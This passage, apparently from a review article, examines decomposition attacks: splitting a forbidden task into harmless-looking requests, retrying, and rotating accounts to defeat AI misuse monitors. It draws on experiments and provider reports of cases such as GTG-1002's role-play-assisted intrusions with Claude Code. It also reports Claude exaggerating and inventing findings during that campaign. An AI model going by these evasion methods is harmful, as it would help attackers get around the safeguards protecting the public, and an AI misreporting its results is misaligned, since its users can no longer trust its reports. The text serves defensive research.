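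Part of this rise comes from counting requests instead of people. If $f$ is the share of benign users who never get their answer, the bound becomes $1 - f/d$, which does not depend on $R$. In the last row of the table, 0.063 per cent of benign users never get an answer, compared with 1 per cent in the first row. A provider willing to refuse 1 per cent of benign users every time they asked could hold the ASR at 80 per cent however many attempts it allowed, though those users would find the service very annoying.

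Random refusals that do not persist fare much worse. If each attempt at piece $i$ gets through with probability $r_i$, independently of earlier attempts, the attacker's chance of collecting every piece is

$$\prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right]$$

If three lists each get through half the time, the chance of obtaining all three is 12.5 per cent with one attempt at each and 91 per cent with five. The chance approaches certainty as $R$ grows unless $r_i$ is zero for some piece. That means refusing the piece to everybody, much as Quist's keystone principle requires for state secrets.

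The attacker also learns from each decision whether an attempt worked, but the service doesn't learn whether the request came from an attacker or a contractor. In simulations, attackers who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked their requests had a median success rate of 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for a fixed approach.

### Ten policies on executable tasks

The theorems concern an ideal monitor, so Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tested real ones. They began with about 500 synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright, a helper model that does not refuse requests could not complete it alone, and the service answered each piece when asked for it separately. The combined program also had to run and pass its tests. This left 262 tasks, of which 91 had at least ten matched benign requests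 for every piece. Language models wrote the benign requests, which counted only if the service's answer passed the same tests as its answer to the attacker's request.

These conditions address several weaknesses of earlier experiments. The helper actually needs the guarded model, and no language model has to judge whether an attack worked. The researchers also rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that no monitor could succeed by recognising the attacker's style. They added 1.5 million requests from public sources as ordinary traffic, mostly from WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT.

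An acceptable policy could refuse at most 1 per cent of matched benign requests and 0.5 per cent of ordinary traffic. One of the ten policies applied no defence, and another was given privileged information about exactly which piece each request would provide. The researchers scored the policies on 21 held-out tasks and used the rest of the 91 tasks for training and setting thresholds. They then scored the policies on 23 more tasks from unfamiliar families. The table gives results, in per cent, for six policies with one attempt per piece.

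| Policy | Held-out tasks: ASR | Held-out tasks: benign refused | Unfamiliar tasks: ASR | Unfamiliar tasks: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, a single-request filter | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
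| Exact record of all pieces released to anyone | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

"Benign refused" refers to matched benign requests. No policy met both limits and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by more than about 2.4 percentage points. The monitor with a running summary stopped nearly every attack on unfamiliar tasks, but only by also refusing almost two-thirds of the innocent users who wanted the same help. The privileged policy kept one record for the whole service and refused any request that would complete a set, regardless of who had received the other pieces. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers with new identities succeeded every time.

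Most of the monitors could distinguish requests for relevant pieces from ordinary traffic, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for five of the eight scores tested. They failed because they couldn't tell an attacker's request from a matching benign one. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the median monitor blocked attackers' requests 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

That ratio is expected, because the rotation made the attacker's role random. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether real attackers resemble ordinary users. It does show that existing monitors lose a good deal more than is unavoidable.

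Retries had a large effect here too. In a separate check with a fixed attack, a simple word-based filter held the attack success rate to 9 per cent within the limits, and a monitor that matched requests to known pieces held it to zero. After one retry, both figures rose to about 99 per cent.

### Why the two papers disagree

The benign traffic explains much of the difference. Sun, Li and colleagues took their benign requests from general collections of instructions, then removed any that were repetitive or flagged by a safety filter. Few of the remaining requests would ask for the same help as an attacker. In the later tests, thousands of benign requests did, and TwinGate had to stay within a limit that applied only to those requests.

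Both papers' figures could be true of the same monitor. In one of the later simulations, matched benign requests made up 0.061 per cent of benign traffic. Refusing all of them would add only 0.061 percentage points to a monitor's overall false-positive rate, well within TwinGate's 0.2 per cent. The exact record in the table refused a quarter of matched benign requests, but in that mixture it would have refused only about 0.016 per cent of all benign traffic.

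Sun, Zhao and colleagues reject this way of counting because it can make a policy look less disruptive than it is. Adding unrelated traffic lowers the refusal rate without helping any of the people whom the monitor turns away. Still, the overall rate matters to a provider. Refusing a quarter of requests in a tiny category might be reasonable if that category contributes to weapons, but unreasonable if it is everyday programming. The researchers chose the 1 per cent limit, and their conclusion that no tested policy is usable depends on it.

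The papers also define success differently. TwinGate's recall counts an attack as caught once the monitor blocks a single part, even if the attacker could ask for that part again. The later paper measures whether the attacker ends up with every piece. TwinGate's live tests did use an attack success rate, and further attempts hardly raised it. But the formula for independent retries assumes that the service is in the same state at each attempt, whereas TwinGate keeps a record of failed attempts. If the monitor is stricter with later requests because they resemble those failures, it will also be stricter with matched benign requests, which the live tests did not include.

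TwinGate's failure to block any requests is also weak evidence against its design. The researchers used the published version without retraining it, and their adaptation cut each request to 64 tokens. The typical request had well over a thousand, so the monitor processed less than 5 per cent of it, and much of that was boilerplate. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate separated relevant requests from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.78. It still blocked nothing within the two limits, because nearly all the relevant requests had almost the maximum similarity score and no threshold could divide them. Settings that met only the limit on matched benign requests blocked 43 to 63 per cent of ordinary traffic. Training on long programming requests might change these figures, but it could not make identical requests distinguishable.

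### How far the results reach

All 91 tasks are synthetic programming exercises, chosen because a computer can check the result. Questions about biology or chemistry may split into pieces differently, and ordinary users may ask for those pieces more or less often. Language models wrote the benign requests, and the researchers decided how to group them. They tested versions of DeepSeek available on one day in July 2026. Nobody outside the providers knows how often ordinary users ask for the same pieces as attackers, and even the providers have no direct record of who pools answers.

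Better data would be hard to obtain. Lee (2026) notes in *Inference-Layer Security* that no public labelled dataset of adversarial use exists, and generates an artificial one. On that data, a detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels, but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a provider's safety team would realistically have. A provider could therefore have a good monitor without being able to confirm that it is good.

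Research on a related problem, model copying, does use real traffic. People can copy a model by training another model on many of its answers, and they may spread the requests over many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) hid simulated copying campaigns among real WildChat users. A monitor that looked for related requests across accounts caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms. Monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially none.

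Khilar also proves a limit much like non-identification. Suppose a group of ordinary users who behave exactly like the campaign appears in a given week with probability $\pi$. A test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ then catches the campaign at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. If such groups appear in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, it can catch at most 10 per cent of campaigns. When the attacker's accounts made up 2.5 per cent or less of the total, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive. The campaigns in these tests sent about 1,640 requests a week, and someone who needs only three lists leaves far less evidence to detect.

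Khilar cites an Anthropic report of campaigns to copy a model that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is evidence that some attackers can obtain identities in bulk, though these attackers were not trying to assemble a forbidden answer.

### Evidence from outside the record

The theorems cover monitors that use only the requests and whatever links between them the service already has. A defence can do better with independent evidence about who will combine the answers, such as reliable links between accounts based on verified identities, payment details or a reputation built up over time. Even partial links can help. When Khilar's method started with 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign's full set, although it was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds fitted to the test data.

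Other measures make new identities harder to obtain or limit attempts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the source of the BSD questions, acknowledges that an attacker could get round its buffer of suspicious requests by changing accounts. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder or more expensive to create, and notes that creating and switching accounts may itself look unusual. A limit on attempts would lower $R$ in the second theorem, but only if an attacker could not get a fresh allowance with each new account.

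A provider may also be able to observe how its model's answers are used. If an AI agent works inside the provider's own systems, records of its actions can show answers being combined, which the text of separate requests cannot. Trustworthy reports of what users did with earlier answers would serve the same purpose. Neither method would detect a person who compares three lists on paper.

Finally, the provider can limit the information an attacker can combine. It can reserve some pieces for authorised users, restrict the tools an agent may use, or give less detailed answers. These measures work without identifying the attacker, but contractors without authorisation would also lose access to the building permits. Identity checks exclude people who cannot or will not prove who they are, and they require the provider to hold more personal data.

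## Evidence from real misuse, human trials and provider practice

Police and AI providers have described people who got help with harmful plans through requests that each looked ordinary. These accounts usually establish what the person asked, but contain much less about why they asked in that way or whether the answers affected what happened next. Providers also know only about the cases they detect, and they choose which of those to publish, so the published cases can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

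### An explosion and a hiring fraud

In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing one person and injuring seven. Police described it as the first incident in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. Quoting press reports, Brown and colleagues use the case as their opening example of covert misuse, because the man asked about ammunition, the law on fireworks and similar subjects rather than how to build a bomb.

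The case is weaker evidence of a decomposition attack than it first appears, because nothing in this account shows that the man had met a refusal or was trying to avoid one. He may simply have asked the practical questions that anyone with his plan would have. A search engine could also have answered questions of this kind, so ChatGPT may have given him almost no uplift.

A hiring fraud provides clearer evidence of divided work. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes account operators who used the company's models at every stage of getting a remote job under a false identity. They generated résumés and cover letters for invented applicants, references from invented acquaintances, and answers to interview questions. Once an applicant appeared to have been hired, the operators used the models to do the job and to make up excuses for avoiding video calls. The methods resembled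 those of a scheme that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine who the operators were or where they were.

A June follow-up, also called *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), describes a division of labour between people as well. A core group tried to automate the résumés, while people who were probably contractors filled in applications and answered employers' questions.

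Brown and colleagues treat the scheme as a decomposition attack because it uses harmless tasks, such as drafting a cover letter, to deceive an employer. But the operators did not need to infer anything. The documents were combined when an employer read them, much as the steps in DecompBench were combined in the simulated company's files. Matching benign requests are also unusually common here, because huge numbers of honest job-seekers want help with the same documents.

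OpenAI banned dozens of accounts after its first investigation of the job-application scheme. In reporting on each of its two investigations, it wrote that it could not assess the scheme's impact without information from others. Measuring that impact would require finding out how many applicants got jobs, and how many would have got them with résumés written without AI.

### Hacking in small steps

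Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of splitting. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The group's software divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. It then tracked progress and combined the results across sessions. This is close to the structure in the theoretical work, except that the copies of Claude carried out the intrusions instead of only supplying information.

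Besides disguising the attack by splitting it into smaller tasks, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so the case combines a decomposition attack with something like a jailbreak. Nobody has published a test of how far the group would have got with either method alone.

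Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the human operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. This is good evidence that Claude saved labour, but its share of the work does not measure uplift, because a well-resourced group that relied mostly on standard hacking tools might have broken into some of the same organisations with more staff. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

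OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about a Russian-speaking malware developer whom the company banned. ChatGPT refused his direct requests, so he asked for general-purpose pieces of code instead. OpenAI believes he assembled them elsewhere, but it could not verify what happened outside its service. It found no evidence that he had gained abilities he could not have got from public sources.

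OpenAI looked for new capabilities, whereas Anthropic counts gains in speed, scale and depth as uplift. A group that breaks into ten organisations in the time it once needed for one has therefore gained a great deal by Anthropic's standard but nothing by OpenAI's. Neither company had a comparison group, so both had to judge from the conversations what the attackers could have done without the model.

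OpenAI's investigation also found a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each appeared to concentrate on a single technical job. Many were active during the same short periods, and OpenAI found enough in common among the accounts to ban them together. So spreading work over several accounts does not always stop a provider from linking it, although a provider would not know about the clusters it had failed to connect.

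### Fragmented work in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers the period since December 2025, contains the most direct evidence that splitting up a harmful task works against a real service. An Iranian actor used free accounts to develop spying software and fake login pages, and split the projects into individually benign web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed less consistently when the actor later split the work across smaller sessions.

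The published account doesn't give a success rate for the fragmented requests, so the size of the difference is unknown. It also doesn't include a count of victims. The actor used Claude to build and test the tools rather than to run live attacks.

Anthropic found the same behaviour among people developing conventional weapons, who in four cases spread the work over many sessions to conceal its purpose. One group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

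That is unusually good evidence that people used a model's answers in the physical world, but the evidence that those answers made a decisive difference is weaker. The people in these four cases already had expertise and access to hardware, and Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group fielded a working weapon. Claude may have saved them the cost of hiring programmers, which could still matter a great deal to a small group under sanctions.

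Another actor used Claude to buy goods with military uses for Russian customers. Anthropic notes that the requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane". But some of the actor's other documents openly described evading European trade controls, which gave investigators context that the purchase enquiries lacked.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, the ability to coordinate many steps, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. Since all of these people had been caught, the finding may not apply to those who avoided detection.

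The success of an operation can be hard to establish even when its operators write reports about it. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers an OpenAI report from October 2026 on a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees did interviews and wrote articles, apparently without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation. ChatGPT wrote some of the material, but much of the other work depended on people and a convincing front organisation. OpenAI believes that the campaign led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. However, it could not confirm all of the operators' claims, and it found that they had asked its models for incidents they could take credit for.

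### A laboratory trial with novices

These cases don't show how much a person can do with good answers and no experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 volunteers in a physical laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI tools. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had the equipment but no instruction, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did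 not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

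Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 40.4 per cent with language models and 18.8 per cent without. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing and maintaining cells, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group had the higher completion rate in 21. A statistical model fitted to all five tasks after the trial estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74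 to 2.62.

The result suggests that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and were unlikely to have helped them enormously. It is easy to misread as proof of no effect, because the headline figures are very close and slightly favour novices who didn't use the models.

### From an answer to an ability

The trial also provides some evidence about why good answers did not lead to more completed work. In the cell task, participants got step-by-step instructions they could follow. In a DNA assembly task, however, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer also does not know which question to ask next. The language-model group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

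Some of the difficulty was physical. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach skills such as sterile technique better than text does. Participants who used the models more did not do better in the cell task, so a lack of answers was probably not the main obstacle.

This limits what the multiple-choice gains described earlier can show, because laboratory participants also had to apply each answer, notice when something went wrong and repeat the work until it succeeded.

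Hong and colleagues did not test a decomposition attack. The models had no separate safety filters, so participants had less need to split their questions than an attacker using a public service would. Participants also received a working laboratory and supplies. Both conditions made success easier than it would be for a novice acting alone. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks and could study outside working hours, which the trial's rules prohibited.

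The trial cannot show what later models would do. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems specialised for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the tasks where their participants got stuck. Better tools might also require less skill in asking questions. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also did not include experts, who can recognise a bad answer, already know the manual techniques, and may need only one missing piece of information. Anthropic's September 2026 cases concern such people. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user carry out dangerous biological research, but it no longer gives that assurance about its current models.

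One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical, partly because its filters blocked the work on stronger models, so the scientist could use only the weakest ones. In another case, someone used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application about pox viruses in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

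Both estimates come from reading conversations, and nobody measured how long the scientists would have taken without Claude. A finished grant application is also not evidence that the experiments would work. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so the cases are examples of dual-use assistance rather than proven attacks.

### Reviewing accounts

OpenAI says it investigates patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges because many requests from malicious users fall into a "gray zone", such as translating a text or modifying code. This is the stateful approach that Brown and colleagues recommend, with human investigators as well as automated checks.

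Filters that check single requests are still useful, because one suspicious request can lead investigators to the others. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic then investigated and found a hidden platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. That request was openly concerning, however, and Anthropic might have had no reason to investigate if every request had looked ordinary.

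A high volume of activity can also be a clue to misuse. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests at several per second, faster than any person could type, and its sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make in a given time, would slow an operation like that but do little against someone who needs only three lists to identify a city. In describing its response to GTG-1002, Anthropic mentions bans, better filters and early-warning systems, but no new rate limit.

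Banning an account is useful only if the person cannot easily open another. The operator of the hidden platform regained access within days. In a separate campaign to copy Claude's abilities, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. These were organised groups with money and technical staff, and an ordinary person might find a ban harder to get around. Still, some real attackers can evidently create the situation that the ideal monitor faces in the theorem on unlinkable accounts.

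Identity checks are meant to make this harder. Anthropic requires verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. Most users therefore don't have to prove who they are, but an account that never looks suspicious may never be checked. Stolen access keys are another problem, because the provider will attribute the thief's requests to the legitimate owner.

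OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that people can combine harmless outputs for a harmful purpose. Neither appears to publish how often it detects this, how much of a user's history it examines, or how many innocent people it investigates. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare the companies' practice with the detection rates in experiments. They also cannot tell whether refusing to answer one piece of a task prevented the attacker from finishing it.

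### Full access for a few

A provider can decide in advance who may make requests, so that it doesn't have to judge intent from the requests themselves. Anthropic argues for this approach in biology. In two of its cases, scientists used Claude to study and redesign toxins, research that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's filters target help with known weapons, so they mostly let the scientists continue. Anthropic concludes that no filter can reliably tell good uses from bad in such technical areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

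Anthropic adds that other developers have taken similar steps with their advanced biology capabilities. OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity users.

Tiered access works only if the provider knows which part to withhold, as with Quist's keystone principle for state secrets. Restricting advanced hacking functions would not have affected the hiring fraud, which needed only cover letters and interview answers, and would have had little effect on the questions in Las Vegas.

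Trusted access also has to stay with the people who received it. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed to get the model, but it stole working access keys for several providers from one company's systems.

### Costs for ordinary users

To review an account, a provider has to keep and examine what its owner wrote. Anthropic considers some data retention necessary for detecting misuse in advanced biology. Some customers use services that promise not to keep their text, for example because they handle confidential information. The hidden platform used one of these services to conceal its traffic. If providers stopped offering them, they would remove one way to hide misuse, but they would also take a protection away from other customers.

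These records can contain very sensitive information. While investigating the copying of its model, Anthropic found that some Chinese AI companies had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. The conversations included names, email addresses, internal company documents and working passwords, and the customers had not chosen to deal with Anthropic. The investigation had a legitimate purpose, but it shows how much an investigator can read while looking for something else.

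Anthropic shares some of its findings with governments and other companies. It suggests that early knowledge of dual-use research could support policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. A scientist's questions to a chatbot could therefore reach the authorities even if the research was lawful. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions in its biology cases because publishing them could expose people to harm.

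Identity checks mostly burden people who have reasons to stay anonymous or cannot get the required documents. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule based on location or employer would exclude those scientists along with the few whose work was worrying.

Security researchers face a similar problem, since they study the same weaknesses as criminals. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, describes a researcher who lost his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after he wrote about taking control of his own television. He denied having used OpenAI's service to find or exploit weaknesses, and OpenAI had not confirmed what prompted the ban. We can't tell from one unverified complaint how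 often this happens, but it does show why providers need an appeal process that works.

Trusted-user programmes could help such researchers by giving them fuller answers than the public gets. But these programmes favour people with a recognised employer over students and independent researchers who may have equally good reasons to ask.

### When no provider has all the pieces

A provider can review only what passes through its own service. Suppose the user trying to identify the secret city gets the job adverts from one company's chatbot, the building permits from another's, and the staff fares from a model running on a home computer. Each company would see only one of the three lists, however carefully it reviewed the user's account.

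Attackers already use several models. OpenAI observes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, so at least two providers have dealt with this kind of fraud. The hidden platform for life scientists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

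A network of dating apps divided the work of deceiving its users among three AI models. Claude wrote messages for thousands of invented characters, a smaller model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model produced pictures. Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange with Claude, whose instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. At least 25,000 people talked with the invented characters in two weeks.

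Providers can close part of this gap by sharing information. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and Anthropic shared its findings about the dating apps with the companies whose models the apps used. Such exchanges mostly happen after someone has identified an operation. To recognise three harmless requests at three companies as parts of one task, the companies would have to compare the activity of users whom none of them yet suspected. A shared record of that activity would intrude on users' privacy much more than any single provider's logs, and it would still omit activity on models that people run themselves.

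Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) predicted that malicious users would run their models locally by the following year, where providers could no longer see what they did. Anthropic's 2026 cases show that many still used a commercial service, some of them at considerable trouble and expense. That suggests the hosted models offered something they could not get as easily elsewhere. But people who had moved entirely to their own computers would not appear in a provider's report. One actor who built military targeting software with Claude also connected it to a model running on an internal network.

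Training local models on the answers of hosted ones can narrow the gap in capability between them. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on a more capable model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even if few of those answers concern dangerous subjects, and it does not inherit the original's safeguards. If such a model becomes available to download, an attacker can ask it the forbidden question directly, without splitting the question up or leaving a record with any provider.
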